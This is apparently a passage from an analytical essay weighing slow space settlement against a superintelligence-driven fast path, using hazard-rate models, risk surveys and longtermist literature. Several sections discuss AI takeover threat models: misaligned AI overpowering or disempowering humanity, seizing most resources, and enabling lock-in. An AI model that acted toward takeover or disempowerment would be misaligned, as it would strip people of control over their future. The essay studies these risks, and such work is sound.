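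Olson calculates how much territory a single rival could take from humanity. Suppose astronomers see a civilization three billion light-years away just beginning to expand, and humanity sets out at once at the same speed. By the time its light arrives, the rival has a head start of about three billion years. Olson's formula implies that humanity would keep 97 per cent of the region it could otherwise have reached if both travelled at a tenth of light speed, 35 per cent at half, and 6 per cent at nine-tenths. Humanity would end up with the largest region if physics limited everyone to about three-quarters of light speed, because above that speed the rival gains more than humanity does.

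The grabby model gives precise numbers, but it relies on the idea of hard evolutionary steps, which Kipping notes other researchers have strongly challenged. Still, one of its results follows the same logic as his own. If expanding civilizations develop from quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilization to have existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 ever expand. Evidence of many past quiet civilizations in the galaxy would therefore make our own expansion look less likely, with or without a singularity.

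### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument also favors a small future, but it doesn't rely on astronomical observations. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity settles the galaxy, they will be among the very first of all the people who ever live. According to the argument, it would be surprising to find yourself so near the beginning, so you should expect the total number of people to be smaller.

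Suppose there are only two possible futures, equally likely at first. In the short one, 200 billion people are ever born, and in the long one, 200 trillion. You are roughly the 100-billionth person born.

| | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| People ever born | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of having exactly your birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
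| Probability after the doomsday argument | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability with the self-indication assumption as well | 50% | 50% |

Your birth rank is a thousand times more likely in the short future, so the argument cuts the odds of the long future against the short one by a factor of a thousand. The same reasoning would cancel much of the benefit of a singularity. If digital people made the future 10,000 times larger, the argument would also make that future 10,000 times less likely relative to the smaller one.

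Newberry replies that the argument gives only a starting estimate that other evidence can change. He also points out that, given infinite time, the argument implies an infinite expected number of people. In its usual form, it gives a 1 in 10 chance that the total will exceed ten times the number born so far, a 1 in 100 chance that it will exceed a hundred times that number, and so on without end. But the second point fails if physics limits the total. With a ceiling of 6 × 10⁴¹ lives, the estimate for digital people in the Milky Way, the same formula gives an expected total of only about seven trillion.

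The main reply is the self-indication assumption, under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from everyone who might have existed. A future with a thousand times as many people gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist. This multiplies the odds of the long future by a thousand, which exactly cancels the thousandfold reduction from considering your birth rank, as in the last row of the table.

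But the self-indication assumption also favours universes with many civilizations at our stage. Suppose that either one galaxy in a billion produces such a civilization and it always expands, or every galaxy produces one and only one in a billion expands. The sky would be equally empty in either case. The second case has a billion times as many people in our position, so the assumption favours it by a billion to one, and humanity would almost certainly never settle the galaxy.

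Kipping gets a milder result by holding the chance of expansion fixed and varying how often civilizations arise. The assumption then favours a universe about 63 per cent infected, with many civilizations but still some room for new ones. Sandberg and colleagues do not weight their estimates this way, so their reassuring conclusion about humanity's survival depends partly on omitting the assumption. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, which is a good reason not to let either the doomsday argument or its main reply settle the odds for the slow path or the fast one.

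## Survival odds and the expected size of each future

The empty sky and the doomsday argument leave humanity's odds open, so any estimate has to start from the dangers themselves. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given century. If the hazard rate r stays the same, the chance of surviving n centuries is:

chance of surviving = (1 − r)ⁿ

If humanity has a 1 per cent risk of dying out each century, it has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 500 years but only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years. The shorter of Karnofsky's two delays therefore barely affects the odds of settlement, while the longer one almost rules it out, even though they look identical on a chart of the galaxy's history. The two delays are equivalent only for a civilization with a very low risk of dying out each century.

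| Hazard rate per century | Chance of surviving 500 years | 2,000 years | 100,000 years | Wait that adds up to a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 90% | 105,000 years |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 37% | 10,500 years |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 0.004% | 1,050 years |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 1 in 600 million | 520 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | Practically zero | 100 years |

The 2,000-year column is probably closest to how long the slow path would take. It allows several centuries before anyone can afford a world ship, about four more centuries for the voyage to Proxima, and most of a thousand years for the colony to build its own starships. Until then, a disaster in the Solar System could end the project.

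Natural dangers alone would not make such a wait very risky. Newberry cites a study that puts the natural risk of extinction at probably less than 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent a century, based on how long our species has lasted. Ord's estimate is ten times lower. The higher hazard rates in the table would have to come from human activity.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also raises the estimated chance of surviving for a very long time. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent per century. The chance of surviving 100,000 years is then 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the safer case. Using the average of the two rates would give 0.6 per cent.

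### Estimates of the risk

Newberry collects total-risk estimates by the philosopher John Leslie, Ord, participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) adds one by the astronomer Martin Rees.

Several newer estimates concern AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* summarizes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that brought together superforecasters and experts on particular dangers from June to October 2022. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts conducted in May and June this year. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covered a warning by Evan Hubinger,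 who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

| Who | When | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From any cause** | | | |
| Leslie | 1996 | Existential catastrophe within 500 years | 30% |
| Rees | 2003 | Collapse of civilization by 2100 | 50% |
| Conference participants | 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 |
| Metaculus users | 2021 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
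| AI experts | 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100, if AI advances rapidly | 15% |
| **From AI** | | | |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 10 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or something similarly bad | 5%, or 10% on one version of the question |
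| AI experts | 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI advances slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

The survey and tournament figures are medians, and they do not all measure the same thing. The 2026 survey counts disasters that kill a tenth of the population, from which humanity could recover, so it probably overstates the risk of extinction. But it leaves out an AI takeover that kills few people and permanently ends human control of the future.

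That survey is still useful because the same experts considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about 30 per cent of the catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and two-thirds in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a very large one happened.

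Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures such as Hubinger's have no data behind them and seem more scientific than they are. The first point is hard to dispute, because nobody can count past extinctions of technological civilizations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The two groups' estimates of the danger from AI differed sixfold, and their forecasting records don't show which group's estimate to trust. But anyone who chooses between building superintelligence and waiting has to judge the risks, and giving a range of numbers at least makes that judgement explicit.

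Most of these estimates also cover only the current century. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years. Ord is more optimistic and puts the total risk over all time at about one in two, which implies a 60 per cent chance of long-term success if humanity survives the next hundred years.

### The largest danger and a possible protector

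Ord attributes more than half of this century's existential risk to AI. But a superintelligence that did what people wanted might protect them from the other risks. It could spot a new pathogen early, design a vaccine within hours, or help rival governments verify that they were keeping an agreement. Bostrom has suggested that AI could put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Such an entity would need enormous power, and people might be unable to remove it if it used that power badly.

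Suppose superintelligence brings a single 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and makes humanity safe if that catastrophe is avoided. The chance of survival is then 90 per cent. A civilization that waits five centuries, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe in each, has nearly the same chance (0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent). Waiting longer would reduce its chance to below 90 per cent, while a lower risk per century would increase it.

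Waiting might be less safe than this suggests, because somebody could build superintelligence despite a ban. If a ban had a 20 per cent chance of failing in any century, and each failure brought a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, this alone would add a risk of 2 per cent a century. Over five centuries, that would be about as dangerous as building superintelligence at the start.

A short delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to make superintelligence safer. With a background hazard of 1 per cent a century, waiting 100 years to cut the one-off risk from 10 to 5 per cent would raise the chance of survival from 90 to 94 per cent. If the delay did not reduce the one-off risk, the chance would fall to 89 per cent.

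Baum and colleagues write that speeding up a technological breakthrough could be a priority if the breakthrough can happen before a catastrophe, and that speeding up space colonization could be a priority if colonization can happen before both the breakthrough and the catastrophe. The second condition looks very hard to meet, because the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050, many centuries before any plausible date for a self-sufficient colony around another star.

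### What spreading out protects against

Carl Sagan wrote that every surviving civilization must become spacefaring in order to stay alive. The arithmetic behind this idea is impressive. If ten colonies each had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in a century, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in 10²⁰. But some dangers could strike every colony together, so a better formula is:

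hazard for the whole civilization ≈ shared danger + (separate danger for each colony)ⁿ

Here n is the number of colonies. If the colonies share a danger of 0.1 per cent a century and each also faces a separate danger of 1 per cent, a second colony cuts the risk of losing them all from 1.1 to 0.11 per cent. Further colonies barely help, because almost all the remaining danger is shared.

| Danger | Colonies elsewhere in the Solar System | Colonies around other stars |
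|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change | Good protection | Good protection |
| A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | Little protection | Good protection if they are far apart |
| An engineered pandemic | Some, if they stop arrivals in time | Good protection while voyages take centuries |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Little protection | Little protection if it can send probes after them |
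| Collapse of the vacuum of space | None | Little or none, since the collapse would spread at the speed of light |

Thorstad points out that settlement protects best against the risks people worry about least. Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Removing both would eliminate less than 1% of his total estimated risk of one in six. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

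He accepts that colonies separated by many light-years would be safer, because they might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another system, but he objects that people won't settle that far apart for millennia. That is a good reply to anyone who wants a Mars base to make this century safer. On the slow path, however, people do eventually reach those distances, and settlement could then end much of the danger from disease and war. They would first have to survive about 20 centuries without that protection.

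Spreading much further might even raise the hazard rate. Ord points out that if any one system could cause a disaster that reached all the others, every new colony would add another chance of it. Suppose each system had a one in a trillion chance per century of triggering vacuum collapse with a high-energy experiment. A galaxy of 100 billion settled systems would then face a hazard of about 10 per cent a century. Nobody knows whether such an experiment is possible. Newberry cites an upper limit of 1 in 10 million per century on the chance of a natural collapse, along with calculations that put it vastly lower.

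### Why high risk implies a short future

Thorstad starts with a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century has the same value, that the hazard rate never changes, and that any catastrophe means extinction. The expected number of future centuries is the chance of surviving the first, plus the chance of surviving the first two, and so on:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r ≈ 1/r

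A hazard rate of 20 per cent per century gives an expected future of four centuries. At 1 per cent it is 99 centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is 999. To last a billion years on average, a civilization would need a hazard rate of one in ten million per century. If the risk is high now and stays high, the expected future is short, however many stars are available.

In the model, cutting this century's risk by some fraction also adds only that fraction of a century to the expected future, so removing the risk entirely adds one century. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent adds half a century, the same as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, because the risk returns to its old level next century and the expected future is much shorter at 20 per cent than at 2.

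Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. His figure refers to the risk over all of time, which Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing with the risk in a single period. If the risk is a constant 1 per cent per century, eliminating it for this century adds only 100 years to humanity's expected future. Even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years requires an average risk of about one in two million per century, so making the present safer can lead to an enormous future only if later centuries are that safe.

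A settled galaxy would grow, so later centuries would be worth more than early ones. Thorstad tests this with a model in which value rises with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is then worth nearly 50,000 times the value of the present century if the hazard rate is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 per cent, because a civilization facing the higher rate is unlikely to survive long enough to grow much.

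Superintelligence might lower the hazard rate in every later century, but the reduction would have to be drastic to make the expected future very long. Cutting a permanent hazard of 20 per cent per century by nine-tenths raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 49. Raising it to a billion years would require cutting the hazard by a factor of two million.

### Whether the dangerous period will end

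People who expect both a high risk now and a vast future usually believe in a "time of perils", an idea that Thorstad traces to Sagan. A young technological civilization gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If it survives the dangerous period, it becomes much safer. Its expected future is then roughly:

expected centuries ≈ chance of surviving the perils ÷ later hazard rate

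If the hazard rate is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to one in ten million per century, the expected length of the future is 6.4 million centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the expected length is only about 150 centuries, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that period. For the expected future to be very long, the dangerous period has to be short and the later hazard rate has to be extremely low.

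Thorstad shows how much depends on both conditions. In the table, the hazard rate is 20 per cent during the perils, and the figures show how many present-day centuries a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth. (His text pairs the figure of 160 with a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula gives 16.)

| Later hazard rate | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
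| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the perils will end this way. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting all countries would give a decision-maker at most 20 times as many people to protect. Risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than that. His reply seems hasty, because unity would also remove some dangers, such as nuclear war between states. But he is right that nobody has explained how growing wisdom would make civilization thousands of times safer.

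He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk may rise for several centuries and then fall towards zero.

Thorstad objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas engineered diseases and misaligned AI come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Governments may also spend too little on protection that benefits everyone, because each would prefer others to pay for it.

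He leaves out the possibility that AI might end the perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This possibility matters most for comparing the slow and fast paths. His objections to wisdom, wealth and settlement count mainly against the slow path, which has little else to rely on. But they do not show that the fast path leads to safety. Superintelligence would also invent new weapons, and several rival systems might be as dangerous to one another as rival states are now.

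Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, describes a conflict between the popular beliefs that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important. Someone can hold both by accepting a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will later become low, but they then have to explain what will lower it.

### Tarsney's model of a growing civilization

Thorstad's models count centuries. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, adds the stars that settlers reach in the meantime. The paper compares two ways of spending a million dollars. A public health programme would give people about 10,000 more years of healthy life. Work on preventing catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years, after which settlement begins. The value of the second option is:

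value = p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has wiped out the benefit by time t. Tarsney calls the model the "cubic growth model" because the number of stars reached grows roughly with the cube of time.

| Parameter | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|
| p, the extra chance of surviving 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Speed of settlement | 10% of light speed |
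| People around each star | 300 million |
| People on Earth | 6 billion |
| Stars in the Milky Way | 200 billion |
| Latest end of the future | 100 trillion years |
| r, the yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit | Varied |

Tarsney chose most of these values to disfavour the second option. To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that if everyone alive spent a thousand years working only on survival, the odds would improve by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour.

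The results appear below as multiples of the value of the health programme, with yearly rates converted to centuries.

| r per century | If civilization settles the stars | If it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 0.0001% | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Preventing catastrophes is the better choice if r is below about 1.3 per cent a century with settlement, or about one in 800,000 a century without it. Tarsney's r is slightly broader than a hazard rate, because it also includes the chance that something else, such as another civilization, would fill humanity's place. That would make humanity's survival less important to the universe's total value, but it would not shorten humanity's own future.

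The steepness of the middle column comes from the cube. A civilization with a tenth of the hazard lasts ten times as long, and during that time it reaches about a thousand times as many stars. While settlers are still spreading through the galaxy, the total therefore follows:

expected size ∝ speed³ ÷ r⁴

Halving the hazard rate multiplies the expected size by 16, while doubling the speed multiplies it by 8. Fast ships add little within the Milky Way for a civilization that lasts a billion years, but if a civilization expects to last only 10,000 years, their speed determines how many stars it reaches. Sending probes directly at a tenth of light speed, instead of advancing at half a per cent of light speed, would multiply the shorter-lived civilization's expected size by about 8,000.

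### Letting small chances decide

Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the true value of r strengthens the case for the long-term future. Suppose r is probably about 10 per cent a century, but there is a one in a thousand chance that civilization settles the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is as low as 0.01 per cent. The second option is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Adding a one in a million chance that settlers build Dyson swarms full of digital people raises this to 158 billion times. Nearly all of that value comes from the case where all three happen, which has a probability of one in a trillion before multiplying by p.

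The same issue arises for Newberry's sceptical reader, who gives no chance to settling the galaxy and a 1 in 10,000 chance to settling the Solar System, and who expects digital people to get a trillionth of all resources. Newberry multiplies the number of lives in each possible future by the reader's confidence in that future, then adds up the results. For this reader, his model still gives 10²⁸ future lives. The corrected figure is about 10²³, which is still a billion times his estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth.

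But this reader doubts only space travel and digital people, and still accepts that civilization would last once it had settled the Solar System. Newberry uses an average lifespan of 2.5 billion years for that case, which requires a hazard rate of about one in 25 million per century. At a constant rate of 1 per cent per century, the same settlers would last about 100 centuries, and the expected total would fall from 10²³ lives to about 2 × 10¹⁷. Newberry argues that danger can at most reduce humanity's lifespan to nothing, while safety could extend it by hundreds of millions of years. That is true, but it supports a vast future only to the extent that such safety is likely.

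Many people think something has gone wrong when a one in a trillion chance outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this "fanaticism", or compare it to Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of infinite reward outweighs any earthly loss. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by ignoring the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability, and seeing how large that probability must be before the decision changes. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring chances of about one in 10¹⁸ could be enough to favour the health programme, while on optimistic ones it might take one in 100 million.

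Choosing even smaller probabilities does not seem like a good solution. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of Dyson swarms or very fast settlement might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney reasonably calls this overconfident, since both seem compatible with known physics. It may be better to accept that an expected value alone cannot describe a future. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the hazard rate soon falls to one in ten million per century, and otherwise stays at 1 per cent per century. The average future then lasts about 10 million years, but half of civilizations in that position would be gone within about 7,000 years.

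### The two paths under three sets of assumptions

The last table combines these estimates. On the slow path, 20 centuries pass before colonies around other stars can survive on their own. On the fast path, superintelligence brings a one-off 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, after which the hazard rate falls to one in ten million per century. In both cases a fully settled galaxy supports 2 × 10²⁹ lives per century in habitats.

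| Hazard rate without superintelligence | Expected lives, slow path | Expected lives, fast path | Effect of a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% per century until settlement, then one in ten million | 2.0 × 10³⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁶ | 10% fewer lives |
| 2% per century until settlement, then one in ten million | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁶ | 35% more lives |
| 2% per century forever | 6 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10³⁶ | 30 trillion times as many lives |

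Only the hazard rate without superintelligence changes between the rows, so it determines whether a singularity raises or lowers the expected size. If settlement alone would eventually make civilization safe, the break-even rate is about 0.5 per cent a century. Natural dangers by themselves are far below that, but Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to about 9 per cent for the coming century, which is far above it if the danger lasts.

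The third row differs so much because the slow civilization never fills the galaxy. Its front moves at half a per cent of light speed, so it typically reaches at most a few thousand stars before it dies out. In that row, the fast path would have trillions of times as many expected lives as the slow path even if superintelligence had a 90 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. In the second row, the slow path would have more expected lives if the one-off risk were above 33 per cent.

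These totals leave out any population a misaligned AI might create. They also use the same number of lives per star for both paths. If superintelligence allowed 10,000 times as many people to live digitally, and those people were conscious, the fast path would have the larger total in every row.

The third row could also have the two cases reversed. If rival superintelligences kept the hazard rate at 2 per cent forever, while a slower civilization would have become safe, a singularity would shrink the expected future by a factor of billions, even with much faster ships.

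## Who would live in the settled galaxy

Two settled galaxies can use the same stars for the same length of time and still differ completely in value. One might be full of people who are glad to be alive, another of people in constant misery, and a third of machines that feel nothing. MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, therefore separates making sure that humanity survives from making its future good. In the simplest version:

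value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if humanity survives

MacAskill argues that improving the future may matter more than ensuring that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and its future would then be a tenth as good as the best possible. The expected value is 9 per cent of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10 per cent, while making the future twice as good would raise it to 18 per cent.

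The argument only works if the default future is mediocre. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay in the series, models the value of the future as the product of civilization's scores on several independent challenges. If civilization scored 80 per cent on each of ten challenges, the future would be only 11 per cent as valuable as the best possible one.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that such pessimism ignores how institutions adapt. They compare it to Marx's prediction of a crisis, which was based on real problems in early industrial economies but did not foresee the welfare state. If they are right, the challenges are linked, because a society good at correcting its mistakes would do better on all of them.

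### If AI replaces or outranks humanity

A misaligned AI that killed or overpowered humanity could settle the galaxy itself. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) says that such an AI would probably build a growing civilization, which might reach as many stars as a human one.

Even without AI, another species might take humanity's place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, the essay gives better than even odds that another species would eventually rebuild civilization on Earth. If none did, it gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. Together, these figures imply a 75 per cent chance of a replacement. If the replacement were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as people usually suppose. The figure for aliens looks high, since humanity may well be alone in the observable universe. Lowering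 it to 10 per cent would reduce the chance of a replacement to 55 per cent.

The value of an AI civilization would depend on what the AI wanted. Forethought imagines one that makes paperclips, one that tortures simulations of its enemies, and one that flourishes in its own alien way. Developers could therefore try to give AI good values in case they fail to control it. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a sovereign society on Earth, and keep the resources outside the Solar System for itself.

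The AI safety researcher Nate Soares expects much less from a misaligned AI. In 2022 he argued that superintelligence is necessary for the best futures but far from sufficient, because people would also have to aim it at what they value. He expects that by default it would produce a "valueless wasteland". He suspects that consciousness is an accident of human evolution, so a machine could run a galaxy without feeling anything.

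Soares still thinks it would be a disaster to give up superintelligence for good. He guesses, at odds of about four to one, that aliens or their machines would then eventually overpower humanity. He also guesses that people would make far worse use of the stars without superintelligence to help them. But if aliens stayed away, he expects ordinary humans would do fairly well, as long as dissatisfied groups could always leave and start again elsewhere. If humanity does not meet alien rivals for at least 200 million years, as the model of "grabby" civilizations suggests, slow settlers would have the whole galaxy to themselves for most of that time.

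In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov considers it likely that people will survive and live well while AI takes nearly everything else. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, but a superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no practical reason to treat them badly. Protecting people would take very little of its resources. Nesov thinks training on human writing might give AI just enough goodwill to do this, much as people would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses from extinction if it were easy and safe.

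A future can be huge by present standards and still be a tiny fraction of what was possible. If humanity kept only the Solar System out of four billion reachable galaxies, it would have one of about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. Yet habitats around the Sun could still support about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century, two billion times as many as Earth does now.

Readers of Nesov doubted that a little goodwill would be enough to preserve humanity. Earth receives one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a four-billion-dollar fortune is two dollars, and billionaires do not give two dollars to everyone who wants it. Another reader replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people have also let many species die out. Nesov concedes that a stingy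 AI could kill everyone now alive and later recreate humanity from genetic data and archives, which most people would not consider survival.

### How values could last for billions of years

In the past, nobody could control the distant future because rulers died, their successors had other ideas, and inventions or foreign armies upset their plans. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove each of these limits and allow lock-in, in which some values or rulers stay in place for an extremely long time.

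A dictator could train an AI to imitate him and then copy it. Forethought imagines Stalin doing this until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of him. A regime could also design new minds that sincerely support it, and would then hardly need to watch them. People might edit their own minds too, for example to make a religious belief immune to evidence.

Lock-in does not require a dictator. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in many places, and periodically restart the original to check that later versions still interpreted the rules the same way. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

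Error correction could make such an AI extremely durable. Suppose there are nine copies, each with a one in a thousand chance of damage in any year, and machines compare them annually and restore the majority version. The original is lost only if at least five copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 8 trillion per year, or roughly 0.1 per cent over ten billion years. A flaw shared by all nine copies could still ruin them, and a perfectly preserved constitution might not clearly cover something its writers never imagined.

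A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. Forethought describes rulers who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. Thirty such stages would last more than ten billion years. If the rulers had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first stage, and halved that risk in each later one, they would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting through all thirty. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per stage, their chance would be 4 per cent. The argument therefore works only if rulers keep getting better at holding power, which no government has managed for long.

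Forethought expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. But lasting influence is useful only to people who can tell which changes are good. Immortal rulers would plausibly shape the distant future, but it is much harder to know whether abolishing death would make that future better or worse.

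### Settlements that drift apart

Slow settlers would find it much harder to impose one set of values on the galaxy. A colony 10 light-years away would take 20 years to answer a message, and one at the far edge of the disk would take 150,000. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that before mounted couriers and telegraphs, authority travelled only as fast as a person could. Governments on Earth have coped with delays of months, but by the time a new law reached the far edge of the galaxy, the society it was meant for might no longer exist.

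The settlers' bodies would change too. Each colony would start with a small and slightly different sample of human genes, and its people might alter themselves to suit local conditions. Settling the whole galaxy at 1 per cent of light speed would take about 15 million years. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago, so natural evolution alone would have time to produce new species.

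These changes would not be entirely random, because the groups that spread fastest would claim the most new stars. Suppose two groups make the same 1,000-year voyages, but one pauses for 1,000 years at each stop and the other for 500. After 30,000 years, the faster group would have made 20 hops and the slower one 15. From then on, the faster group would reach every new star in that direction first, whatever else it believed in.

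Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) raises the concern that a race for the stars would favour "locust" values, which lead settlers only to acquire and consume resources. Hanson's model of colonization has a similar result. The fast path could avoid this outcome if one government or AI controlled all the launches, but a race between rival AIs might produce it sooner.

### Whether the settlers would fight

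In 2018 the philosopher Torres argued that such divergence would make space settlement a disaster. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, by Ćirković, summarizes Torres's case that settlers would split into many species with different minds, religions and political traditions. Torres draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a strong ruler live in constant fear of attack. On this view, civilizations in space with terrible weapons would suffer "perpetual anxiety" whenever they were not fighting.

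Ćirković replies that natural selection produced aggression and territoriality, and that minds which no longer reproduced biologically would lose them. This is the weakest part of his reply, because many settlers on the slow path might keep their biological bodies, and competition for new stars would be a kind of selection even among machines. Ćirković himself says elsewhere in the paper that an AI devoted to building spaceships would soon outcompete one devoted to making paperclips.

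His argument that war would be difficult in practice is much better. An attacking fleet would need years or centuries to arrive, while the defenders would have a whole planetary system's resources nearby. If they were about to lose, the defenders could destroy anything worth stealing. The attackers could also find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. Ideologues could spread their beliefs with fewer resources by radio.

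Torres also mentions weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy, and would take tens or hundreds of millions of years.

But Hobbes also thought that people attack out of fear, to stop a neighbour from attacking first, and spare stars elsewhere would not remove that motive. A civilization attacking for this reason would not care whether anything was left to steal. To deter it, defences would have to be strong enough to make a first strike pointless, which is plausible over such distances but not certain.

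Ćirković objects on moral grounds that people would also become more diverse if they stayed on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. If diversity inevitably leads to war, preventing it would require a repressive world government. He argues that history's worst crimes, from religious wars to the Holocaust, came from attempts to impose uniformity. He also thinks that staying home would leave the galaxy to whichever species evolved next.

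### Whether filling the galaxy would be good

Even a peaceful galaxy could contain a great deal of suffering. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) asks whether human expansion would do more good than harm on average, and finds that most of the evidence can support either answer.

| Evidence | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | People have treated one another and animals terribly, and factory farming is recent |
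| Human intentions | People want good lives, at least for themselves | They also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution | It sometimes favours altruism | It spreads genes even when individuals suffer |
| Dealings between groups | Cooperation usually pays | Threatening to torture copies of a rival might pay too |
| Power | Minds that can suffer may be able to protect themselves | Small digital minds might have no power at all |

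Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, scored these and other arguments and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. Anthis warns readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt", since the scores are personal judgements and the arguments overlap. The estimates are still a reason not to assume that a larger future must be a better one.

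Optimists emphasize the progress of the past few centuries and expect richer, wiser people to want less cruelty. Anthis replies that this progress has mostly benefited humans, who may be a small minority of future minds. The largest causes of animal suffering today are farming and life in the wild, and in both the suffering is largely a side effect. Good intentions would not prevent suffering that nobody noticed or thought important.

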